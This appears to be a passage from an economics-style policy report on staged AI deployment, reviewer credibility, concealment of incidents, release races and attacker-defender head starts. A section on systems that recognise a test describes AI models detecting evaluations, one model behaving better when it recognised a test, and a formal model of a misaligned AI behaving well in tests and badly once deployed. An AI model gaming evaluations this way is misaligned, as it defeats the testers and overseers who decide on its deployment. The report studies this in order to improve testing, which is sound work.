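Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although many employees already knew about it. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive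 regulators, but it criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety agency.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide that week and later recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

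In 2024, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. In December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

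The fines came to about $2.1 million, trivial for a company of this size. The permit was worth far more, and the DMV could take it away within about three weeks of the collision. But the threat of losing such a permit also gives staff a reason to say as little as possible after an accident.

A company gains from reporting an accident only if the report costs it less than it can expect to lose by hiding the accident. Suppose its permit is worth $1 billion and it would lose the whole amount if the regulator discovered that it had hidden the accident. If reporting leads to restrictions that cost $100 million, the company gains from reporting when the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. If the restrictions cost $500 million, the chance must be above 50 per cent.

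Cruise was very likely to be found out, because its car had recorded the dragging and emergency crews had come to the scene. Its behaviour may have come more from poor judgement than from calculation. Nobody can tell whether Cruise would have kept its permit if it had given a full account on 3 October, since the DMV cited both the safety of the cars and the misrepresentation when it suspended the permit.

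The 2026 rules make it easier for the DMV to treat an honest company more leniently. The DMV can now cut a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a safety driver, when full suspension is unnecessary. It can suspend a permit for incorrect or misleading information in any submission, and can do so immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. Companies must also send the DMV the full crash reports they file with the federal agency.

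The revision also kept an older requirement that each car store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That data would not have shown the dragging that Cruise left out, which happened after the collision. The DMV can ask for other information relevant to a crash, but this works only if it knows what to ask for and the company has kept it.

### Chosen results and familiar tests

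AI developers have similar opportunities to choose what a reviewer sees. Suppose a careless developer's safeguards survive a red-team exercise three times in ten. If the developer runs ten independent exercises and reports only the best, it has a 97 per cent chance of having at least one success to report.

A developer that runs its own safety tests can report the best of many scores, which favours luck as well as quality. Something similar has happened with rankings of general ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes rather than by safety, before releasing its Llama 4 models.

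One remedy is to give outsiders access to every result, including those from tests the developer abandoned. It matters who chooses and pays these outsiders. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence for independent auditing in general, though a chimney reading is easier to recheck than an opinion about an AI company's safeguards.

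A developer that has already seen a test can also train its model on the test questions or on very similar ones. Zhang and colleagues, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), wrote new arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, so their scores on the public set had overstated their ability. The strongest models did about as well on both sets.

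Unannounced tests with new questions make this kind of preparation less useful. Suppose a reviewer can test a model for 100 kinds of misuse and picks five at random. If the developer has prepared for only 20 of them, the chance that all five are among those 20 is about 1 in 5,000. Such tests also reduce the multitask problem, because the developer cannot tell which work will count. But the reviewer must be able to write good tests for all 100 kinds, and those 100 will not include a danger that nobody has thought of.

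### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Newer models may do better.

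A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. In 2025, Anthropic looked for such an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. In such cases, even an honest developer may give the reviewer a misleading result.

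Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask how to test a system that behaves strategically in this way. In their model, an AI either shares the goals of the person deploying it (aligned) or does not (misaligned). It takes a good or a bad action in each test and in deployment. A misaligned AI gets R from a bad action in deployment, −1 from a good one, and 0 if it is not deployed. If it can recognise tests, it behaves well in all of them and badly once deployed, so the tests cannot distinguish it from an aligned AI.

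Now suppose it cannot tell a test from deployment and does not remember earlier tests. Testers can arrange this by running separate copies of a model from the same starting point. The AI must then behave well with the same probability p every time. If it has to pass all N tests before deployment, its expected payoff is

pᴺ · [(1 − p)R − p],

which is highest when

p = [N / (N + 1)] · [R / (R + 1)].

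With R at 9, a misaligned AI facing one test behaves well, and so passes, 45 per cent of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well on each one 82 per cent of the time but passes all ten only 13 per cent of the time. With 100 tests, its chance of passing them all falls to about one in 100,000, while an aligned AI always passes.

In the ten-test example, a misaligned AI that passes still behaves well in deployment 82 per cent of the time, because it can't be sure that the tests are over. If a good action is valuable enough compared with the harm from a bad one, a principal may prefer to deploy even misaligned systems that face this uncertainty. To do so, the principal must commit to a deployment rule, but a reviewer who cannot make binding promises can still use the tests to screen out misaligned systems.

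Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers its tests but doesn't know how many there will be. This can work just as well if the principal commits to a random number of tests. Without that commitment it achieves nothing, because the principal would sometimes have to deploy the AI after too few tests to be confident in it, and would back out.

The AI may also notice differences between tests and real use. Enough tests will still screen out almost every misaligned system, as long as every clue the AI might see in deployment also appears often enough in tests. Testers may find this hard to arrange, since real use involves real customers and real consequences.

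In the paper's model, the AI system acts only once in deployment, whereas a popular AI system acts millions of times a day. A system that misbehaved once in a million uses would pass 10,000 realistic tests 99 per cent of the time. The results are also purely mathematical, and the paper does not test them on real AI systems. They still give a reason to let outside testers run many copies of a system under conditions close to ordinary use, because a developer that wants to pass a review has little reason to make its own tests so realistic.

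### Making concealment costly

Even good tests before release will miss some faults, so the reviewer also needs to hear about incidents afterwards. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. That protection could matter more for AI than for cars, because a misuse incident may leave no witnesses outside the company.

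The Cruise case offers some evidence for reporting duties. Federal rules already required a crash report, and when Cruise's report turned out to be false, prosecutors had grounds for a criminal case. But this is one case, and it was discovered because another agency had better information, so it can't show how often companies hide incidents.

A large enough fine can deter concealment even if inspectors rarely detect it. In the example above, faking saved the developer $18 million in costs and reduced its expected income by $9.5 million, leaving it $8.5 million ahead. If inspectors catch 6 per cent of fakers, the fine has to be about $142 million to remove that advantage, well above California's $1 million maximum.

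If the reviewer instead refuses the next stage to any faker it catches, detecting the same 6 per cent is enough. A faker's chance of reaching the next stage drops from 0.85 to about 0.8, and care then brings in $19 million more than faking, just above its extra cost of $18 million. If inspectors also wrongly accused 2 per cent of careful developers, they would have to catch about 8 per cent of fakers to keep care worth its cost.

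## Whether the reviewer will refuse the next stage

The threat of losing the next stage works only if the developer believes the reviewer would carry it out. That becomes harder to believe as a deployment grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals have used an AI records system for a year under a temporary permit, and the reviewer then finds that the developer neglected security. Another year of use would bring $60 million of benefits and $80 million of expected harm. But the hospitals have retrained their staff and cancelled their old software, and switching back would cost them $40 million. Refusal would cost society $100 million in lost benefits and switching costs and prevent only $80 million of expected harm, so a reviewer who wants the best outcome would renew the permit.

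If the developer had spent $20 million on security, the expected harm would have been only $10 million. But the developer could foresee the renewal, so the permit gave it no reason to spend the money. The reviewer may have been sincere when it threatened to refuse, but after a year of use, renewing had become the better decision.

To include this in the incentive constraint, let k be the developer's estimate of the chance that a failed review will lead to refusal. Care pays when

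k · (p₁ − p₀) · δ · V ≥ c.

In the first worked example, where every failure led to refusal, care was worth $57 million to the developer and cost $20 million. The developer therefore stays careful as long as k is above about 35 per cent, so the reviewer can excuse quite a few failures before the developer loses the incentive to be careful.

Refusing wider access is usually easier than withdrawing access people already have. A reviewer that keeps a service at 1 million users instead of allowing 10 million disrupts nobody's current work, although the developer may have built data centres for the larger number and will press hard to use them. The risk that the reviewer won't follow through is greatest for revocation, which has to provide the developer's incentive after the last stage. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this risk, but only by giving up refusal as a punishment.

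### Why a lender keeps funding a bad project

The economist János Kornai described a similar problem in socialist economies, where state firms ran up losses because they expected the government to cover them. He called this the soft budget constraint. Many explanations were political, such as the government's fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender interested only in profit can behave the same way.

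In their model, a good project takes one period to finish and a poor one takes two. Each period costs one unit of capital. The founder knows which kind of project she has, but the bank finds out only after it has paid for the first period. Let Π be what the bank expects to get back from a finished poor project, after the cost of monitoring it. The project loses money if Π is less than two. By the time the bank discovers this, however, it has already spent the first unit, so it pays for the second period whenever

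Π > 1.

If Π is between one and two, the bank finishes a project that it would never knowingly have started. The founder of a poor project gains if the bank finishes it and loses if the bank stops it, so a believable threat to stop would keep her from applying.

Suppose each period costs $10 million, and a finished poor project sells for either $40 million or nothing. Closer monitoring raises the chance of a sale, and the bank does best by spending $16 million on monitoring for an 80 per cent chance. Its expected revenue is then $32 million, or $16 million after monitoring costs. Once the bank has spent the first $10 million, paying another $10 million to continue leaves it $6 million better off on average than stopping, although it loses an average of $4 million on the project as a whole.

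Now suppose the bank has only $10 million to lend and must ask a second bank to pay for the second period. The second bank can't see how closely the first is monitoring. If it expected an 80 per cent chance of a sale, it would ask for $12.5 million of the proceeds. But that would leave the first bank only $27.5 million from a sale and, if each extra point of probability costs more than the last, it might monitor only enough for a 55 per cent chance. The second bank would foresee this and ask for $18.2 million, which would further weaken the first bank's reason to monitor. With the costs in this example (25a² million dollars for a probability a), no share of the proceeds satisfies both banks, so the project stops. A founder who expects this doesn't apply.

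If Π₁ is the expected return with one bank and Π₂ the return with two, dividing the capital changes which projects get funded when

Π₁ > 1 > Π₂.

Dewatripont and Maskin also describe a version closer to staged deployment, in which the founder's hidden effort affects how long the project takes. A single bank with plenty of money would have to pay her extra to finish early, but when the capital is divided among several banks, the threat of termination is enough to make her do so.

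A public-spirited lender has an even harder time refusing. If it also counts the founder's benefit, E, it continues whenever Π + E > 1. Suppose the second $10 million would return only $8 million to the lender but benefit the founder by $3 million. A lender that cares only about profit would stop, but one that counts both would continue. A reviewer of AI systems has many more people to consider, including everyone who finds the system useful, so its threat to refuse the next stage is less believable.

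A threat to punish the founder may be no more credible, because the lender may need her to finish the project. Similarly, a reviewer may need the developer's engineers to repair a faulty model. A regulator also can't rely on running out of money to make it refuse, since approving another stage requires none of its capital.

Dewatripont and Maskin show that divided lending can also discourage good projects that take a long time to pay off. A reviewer that could never extend a deadline would likewise block some safe systems whose developers needed longer to prove them safe.

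### Aid paid without the promised reforms

The World Bank's adjustment loans provide a long record of staged payments to governments in return for reforms, such as selling state companies or changing tax rules. In 1992 the Bank found that borrowers had met about half of its conditions, yet it had released nearly all the money.

The World Bank's *Adjustment Lending Retrospective* (2001) reports that, of 292 completed loans from fiscal years 1990 to 1999, 32 per cent involved waivers of conditions, including 9 per cent in which the Bank cancelled a tranche. The other 68 per cent went ahead normally, but they included loans with only one tranche, which the Bank approved after the government had acted. Waivers or cancellations occurred in 39 per cent of loans with two tranches and 63 per cent of loans with three. The extra tranches didn't necessarily cause this difference, since the Bank may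 have divided loans into more tranches where governments were less able to carry out reforms.

The Bank cancelled a tranche in a little over a quarter of the loans that did not go to plan. If a failed AI review led to refusal equally often, care in the worked example would be worth about $16 million, less than the $20 million it costs. The comparison is rough because some waivers covered minor conditions. The Bank also used delay, releasing the second tranche more than six months late in about half of all adjustment loans, although that share fell from 81 per cent in 1993 to 29 per cent in 1999. Delay can hurt a government in a financial crisis, but the government still gets the money.

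Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 World Bank adjustment programmes and found no relationship between the share of the promised money that governments received and whether they carried out the reforms. The conditions may still have had an effect, since some governments may have reformed because they expected the Bank to enforce them. But if the Bank had usually enforced them, governments that reformed should have received a larger share than those that didn't.

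In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, Svensson (2006) blames the way donors budget. They commit a sum to one country and decide later whether to pay it out. By then nobody has another use for the money, and officials may face questions if they don't spend it. Many departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, did as much as 40 per cent of the year's spending in the last two months. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how well their past projects had performed.

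Outsiders press for payment too. Ravi Kanbur, a former World Bank representative, recalled that companies had urged him to release a tranche, some because they had contracts with the government and feared it would not pay them. The reviewer of an AI system can expect similar pressure from businesses that built products on the first stage and need wider access to sell them.

Svensson proposes that donors commit one budget to a group of countries and divide it later according to how well each has done. Refusing one country then frees money for another, so the donor has less reason to pay a country that has done badly. A government that buys AI services could likewise divide one budget among several developers according to their safety reviews. It would need a minimum standard, because the safest of three careless developers may still be dangerous. Svensson acknowledges that recipients might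 collude, and that managers in aid agencies might resist losing their discretion.

When a government met only some of its conditions, the World Bank used to have to "disburse regardless" or risk destabilising the country's economy. In 1995 it tried to make each refusal smaller by introducing floating tranches in Africa, which it paid separately as a government met each condition. An early evaluation found better policy results in countries with floating tranches than in comparison countries. An AI reviewer could likewise decide on each permitted use separately.

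### Medicines sold before the final trial

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some drugs for serious diseases based on early evidence that they are reasonably likely to benefit patients, such as a change in a laboratory measurement. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit. If the trial fails to show this, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

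The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the FDA's accelerated approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The FDA had approved 278 applications this way between 1992 and 2021, and in 2022 companies still had unfinished trials for 104 of them. For 35 of those, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Four applications had trials between five and almost 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's two main health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

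A company that is already selling the drug may have little reason to hurry. Suppose the drug earns $10 million a month and has a 40 per cent chance of failing the trial. If failure would end sales, finishing a year late is worth

0.4 × 12 × $10 million = $48 million

to the company, as long as the FDA doesn't punish the delay. Companies also have reasons to finish, such as convincing doctors and insurers, and some trials run late because patients are hard to recruit. A late trial is therefore weak evidence that a company has been careless, and it doesn't show that the drug fails to work.

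The agency's threat was credible. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13 per cent of the approvals, about 36. Half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, in a period when the FDA was heavily criticised for approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Public attention may have made withdrawal easier, although the figures can't establish that.

In 2022, Congress gave the FDA more authority to make sure that confirmatory trials are under way before approval, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory affairs professionals. Companies must also report the trials' progress every six months. The first change matters more for the commitment problem, because the FDA can use this authority before any patient depends on the drug. An AI reviewer could likewise insist that monitoring and incident reporting be working before the first stage begins.

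The law also set out a process for withdrawing approvals. AJMC (2025), a journal on managed healthcare, discusses the cancer drug Pepaxto. The FDA issued a safety alert about the drug in July 2021, soon after giving it accelerated approval, and withdrew the approval under the new process more than two and a half years later, in February 2024. The maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so the agency did not have to take it away from many patients.

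The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* later identified concerns about three of 24 approvals. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported that the review found no misconduct or systemic problems. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies. It rejected a recommendation to set criteria that would send more applications to its internal accelerated approval council, and so kept its discretion over which ones the council reviews.

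### Who can refuse an AI developer

Several groups could stop or limit an AI release. The table compares their powers, what they usually know and what they would lose by refusing.

| Who decides | Power to refuse | Information | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Can stop any release they control | The most detailed | Lost sales and a weaker position against rivals |
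| The board | Can overrule or dismiss the managers | Mostly what the managers report | A fall in the company's value, or a revolt by staff |
| Investors | Can withhold money if the contract allows it | Financial reports, often little about safety | Their own future profits |
| US federal government | No general licensing power, but some control over exports and its own purchases | Test results, often with the developer's cooperation | Complaints from industry and fear of falling behind China |
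| European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU | Can demand documents and test the model | Lost services for European users |
| US states | Can fine developers under their own laws | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Opposition from companies and possible loss of investment |

The managers know the most and can act fastest, but they can also rewrite their own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer has more to lose from pausing when a rival is close behind, so the new policy removes the promise in the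 situation where it would have been hardest to keep.

A pledge that a company would have broken under pressure posed little threat to its own engineers. A company can also pause without a pledge. Anthropic said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month later. These decisions show that managers sometimes refuse, but a team deciding how much testing to do can't count on them to refuse next time.

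A board has more formal independence. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A board that tried to block a valuable release could face the same pressure from employees and investors, although this dispute was not about refusing a particular release.

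An investor who has promised money in exchange for building data centres can't normally withhold it because of a poor safety test. If an investor stays out of the next funding round, a leading developer may easily find another.

The order that forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market showed that the US government has more influence than its formal powers suggest. But a developer can't tell which failures would lead to such an order.

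The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not settle whether the reviewer will refuse the next stage. The president and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", but it can't block a release unless a law gives it that power.

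The European Union has firmer powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can test a model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh the cost of safety effort in any of the earlier examples. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually have to act after people have started using it, like the reviewer in the hospital example.

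American states have less leverage. California's fines are small for a leading developer, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. A state law that requires outside audits can give officials much better information about hidden effort, but it changes the developer's incentive only if a bad audit has consequences, such as a large fine, a lost government contract or a ban on the next stage.

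### Tying the reviewer's hands

If a reviewer publishes its criteria, others can more easily notice when it grants a stage after a failed review. Publication may not be enough, since the World Bank wrote conditions into legal agreements and still waived them. It may have done so partly because there were so many. In fiscal year 2000 the average adjustment loan had 33 conditions, about 25 of them binding. A government with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each condition would meet all 25 only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent if there were three. With 25 conditions, even a willing government would often need a waiver, so a waiver would attract little attention.

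A short list of firm requirements is therefore more credible than a long one, but it leaves out more safety work, which the developer could then neglect. It may also miss a danger discovered after publication. The reviewer could keep the power to add requirements but commit to publicly explaining any it waives.

Permission could also expire automatically. Under accelerated approval, the FDA has to act to remove a drug, and delay favours the company. If approval instead ended on a fixed date unless the company had finished its trial, finishing a year late in the earlier example would cost it $120 million in sales. The company would have a strong reason to start early and recruit patients quickly.

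Expiry helps most when the reviewer is slow or distracted. It doesn't help much in the hospital example, where the reviewer considers the evidence and decides that renewal is the lesser evil. Expiry could also cut off a safe system if the reviewer has a backlog. One compromise is to stop the developer from adding users when the permit expires, and end existing users' access only after a separate decision. Refusal would then do less harm at first, and the developer would still lose its expected growth.

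An independent decision-maker may find it easier to refuse if it cares less about the immediate harm from refusing. Svensson (1995), in *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?*, reaches this conclusion about aid. Donors who want to help the poor find it hard to withhold money from governments that don't reform, so delegating the decision to an agency less concerned about poverty can leave everyone better off, including the recipients.

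Suppose the reviewer in the hospital example counted only half the cost of refusal. It would weigh $50 million against $80 million of harm and refuse to renew. A developer that expected this would spend the $20 million on security, the harm would fall to $10 million, and the reviewer would renew the permit. Society would gain $30 million over the year after paying for the security work, instead of losing $20 million. But if the developer had been careful and a serious fault appeared anyway, the same reviewer would be too quick to shut the system down.

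Another option is to require two bodies to agree before granting an exception. Dewatripont and Maskin note that renegotiation becomes harder with more parties. If each body would independently waive a failed review 60 per cent of the time, both would do so only 36 per cent of the time. In the worked example, that would raise the value of care from about $23 million to $36 million. Political pressure could still push both bodies in the same direction, especially if one minister can dismiss the people who run them.

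Reputation can also make a costly refusal worthwhile. In the hospital example, refusal costs society $20 million more than renewal. If the refusal convinced one later developer with a similar system to spend $20 million on security and avoid $70 million of harm, the net gain of $50 million would exceed that cost. A reviewer that expects to judge many developers should therefore sometimes refuse a stage that it would grant if it were judging only that case.

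The World Bank had many chances to build such a reputation. Pakistan received 22 adjustment loans between 1970 and 1997, all with a condition to reduce its budget deficit, yet the deficit stayed at about 7 per cent of national output. Svensson quotes a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency as saying that most people responsible for a project have moved to other jobs by the time anyone evaluates it. Similarly, an official who refuses an AI release faces complaints immediately, while the benefit of a tougher reputation may go to a successor. Refusing a small stage for clear carelessness is easier, so a new reviewer could start to build its reputation that way, before many users depend on the system.

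## How rivals, attackers and internal use change the effect

So far, this report has considered one developer and one reviewer. Real developers also face competitors who may launch during a review and attackers who respond to what defenders do. A developer that cannot sell its model can often still use it for its own research.

### Rivals who want to be first

Suppose two developers are competing for the $200 million next stage of the earlier worked example. The first to reach it earns $140 million and the second earns $60 million. A developer that fails its review can repair its model and try again, but it will then come second. Failure costs it $80 million, so care is worth

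(0.9 − 0.6) × 0.95 × $80 million = $22.8 million,

just above its $20 million cost. Without a rival, the chance of a short delay made care worth only $2.9 million. Competition can therefore turn a delay into a real punishment.

A rival can also make careful testing too slow. Suppose testing takes two extra months, the rival will launch in that time, and a failed review ends the deployment. A careful developer launches second and expects 0.9 × 0.95 × $60 million, or $51.3 million, which leaves $31.3 million after the cost of care. A careless developer launches first if it passes the review and expects 0.6 × 0.95 × $140 million, or $79.8 million. The developer will skip the testing unless the review stops at least 77 per cent of careless developers.

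Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models a race of this kind. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and Qi calls it preliminary. Two firms start work at the same time, and each chooses only when to release. Quality q(t) rises with development time, at a slowing rate, and the harm from a release falls as quality rises. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. A firm that releases at time t earns

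e^(−rt) · v(q(t)) · (its market share),

where v is the value to customers and r is the discount rate.

A firm with no rival would wait until a date t_M, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. With two firms, each wants to release just before the other. They keep moving forward until leading is worth no more than following, at a date t* where

e^(−rt*) · v(q(t*)) · α = e^(−r·t_M) · v(q(t_M)) · (1 − α).

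In Qi's numerical example, the leader gets 70 per cent of the market, r is 10 per cent and quality is 1 − e^(−t), which approaches a maximum of one. If time is in years, a single firm would release after 29 months, at 91 per cent of the maximum quality. Two rivals would release after less than five months, at 32 per cent. The best time to release for society is after about 32 months.

### Whether a mandatory delay backfires

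Qi claims that a mandatory delay makes the released models worse. Under such a rule, a firm announces that its model is finished, waits for a period Δ while the model is frozen, and then releases it. According to Qi, the firms still release at t*, so they must stop work and announce at t* − Δ. In the example, a delay of 2.3 months would halve the development time and cut quality from 32 per cent to 17 per cent.

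The paper's equations don't support this. If both firms have to wait, a firm that announces on a given date earns e^(−rΔ) times what it would have earned by releasing on that date without the rule. The factor is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a firm compares the two roles. The firms therefore announce at t*, and their models go on sale Δ later at the same 32 per cent quality. Qi makes this comparison in the appendix but still places the announcement at t* − Δ.

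A delay could lower quality if developers were racing to meet a fixed date. Suppose a government will choose an AI supplier on 1 December and will consider only models already on sale. If the review takes eight weeks and developers can't change the model during it, each developer has to stop work by 6 October.

Freezing is a doubtful assumption in any case, because a developer can usually keep improving a hosted model's filters and monitoring during a limited release. The assumption better suits a drug, which a company cannot reformulate during the regulator's review. Qi accepts that a delay would raise quality if work continued, but even that may be too hopeful. If work could continue, a firm would lose nothing by announcing early, and could still release at t* as before. The delay would matter only if it was longer than t*, in which case it would act as a minimum development time.

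If the developer keeps working on the model, the reviewer may have tested a version that no longer exists. One compromise is to freeze the model but let the developer change the safeguards around it, provided that the reviewer tests the new safeguards.

Reviews tied to evidence largely prevent the race to announce, because a firm gains nothing by submitting a model that will fail. In Qi's example, a minimum quality standard of 93 per cent makes both firms wait until the socially best date, and any standard between 32 and 93 per cent improves on the unregulated race. A tax equal to the harm only delays release from under five months to about nine, because the first firm to release still gets most of the market.

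The standard works this well partly because the model assumes that every system gets safer with time. It includes no separate safety effort for a firm to neglect, and better systems always do less harm. But a system that has become better at finding software flaws may be more dangerous. Qi also notes that firms could release earlier in places without the standard. A reviewer with a backlog could restart the race by accident. If it reviews systems in order of arrival, developers will submit unfinished ones to hold a place, so it should send systems that fail to the back of the queue.

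Qi argues that more competitors lead to earlier and worse releases. With a third firm, the formula gives a release after two months, but this assumes that the leader keeps 70 per cent while the other two split the rest. If the shares were 50, 25 and 25 per cent, three firms would wait between five and six months, longer than two firms do in the original example. The pressure to release early depends on how much more the leader gets than each follower, and adding firms need not increase that gap.

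A large advantage for the leader also discourages staging. A firm that first releases to a tenth of the market gives up nine-tenths of the leader's profit during that stage, so Qi expects limited releases to be shorter and less common where being first matters more. Requiring every firm to follow the same stages removes much of this cost. In the model, voluntary promises to wait can work almost as well, but only if firms can detect and punish a broken promise.

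### Attackers who expect repairs

Staging can also give defenders a head start. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices about who gets access to AI models. But attackers may change their plans when they know defenders are preparing.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access to an AI model gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack begins. How hard the bank works during that time depends on its liability, which is the share of the harm from a breach that it has to pay for.

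Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start. Full liability makes the bank count all the harm, so it spends more on defence. But an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear soon has more reason to search for them now, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents.

The table gives an invented example. Suppose the attacker gains whatever the bank and its customers lose, and hurrying costs it $4.5 million.

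| Bank's spending on defence | Expected harm if the attacker takes its time | Expected harm if the attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $20 million | $24 million |
| $10 million | $12 million | $17 million |

If the bank pays for half the harm, it spends $4 million on defence, because spending another $6 million would save it at most $4 million. The attacker would gain only $4 million by hurrying, so it doesn't hurry. Defence and harm together come to $24 million. If the bank pays for all the harm, it spends $10 million on defence. The attacker would now gain $5 million by hurrying, so it hurries, and the total rises to $27 million.

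If the attacker could not hurry, full liability would bring the total down to $22 million. During the head start, the attacker has no access to the model, so stronger liability can push the bank harder without making the attacker rush as much. Gans finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and that full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the model too. If they lose enough by waiting, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better, and in some cases the best policy is to release the model to everybody immediately or to withhold it. These results apply when the bank's exposure is small to begin with.

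Visible defence might also deter an attacker. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to finding and repairing flaws before the attacker decides how hard to search, which changes what the attacker expects to gain. Whether an attacker hurries or gives up probably depends on how much it can find before the defender makes the repairs.

### How long a head start should be

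In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the length of the head start. They model an AI lab that gives defenders its new AI system immediately, while attackers have to use the previous one for W more weeks. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users then have to install. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, attackers can also study it to work out an exploit.

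Each weekly attempt at a step succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the AI model. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results while playing five personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The table shows the personas' average estimates for two of Anthropic's models.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
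|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25 per cent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. For a single flaw, the estimates therefore imply that an attacker with Opus needs about 11.7 weeks to build an exploit and a defender with Opus about 13.2 weeks to ship a patch. If both sides get Mythos, the exploit takes about 7.1 weeks and the patch 10.2, so the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has Mythos, the patch takes about 1.5 weeks less than the exploit on average, although either side can still finish first.

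In the paper's case study of Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks, and attacks are about a fifth less frequent than after an immediate public release. The direction of this result is more reliable than the number. With one flaw instead of the assumed two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The length also depends on what delay costs the lab, for which Landolt and colleagues had no public data. They chose a value within the range where a limited head start is best in their model.

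To test the result, the researchers varied the estimated probabilities 150 times for each of four changes from one model to the next. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials, most often for Mythos, so moderate errors in the estimates would rarely reverse the conclusion. But the five personas ran on the same AI model and may share its mistakes. The trials also did not test the assumption that attackers stay a full generation behind.

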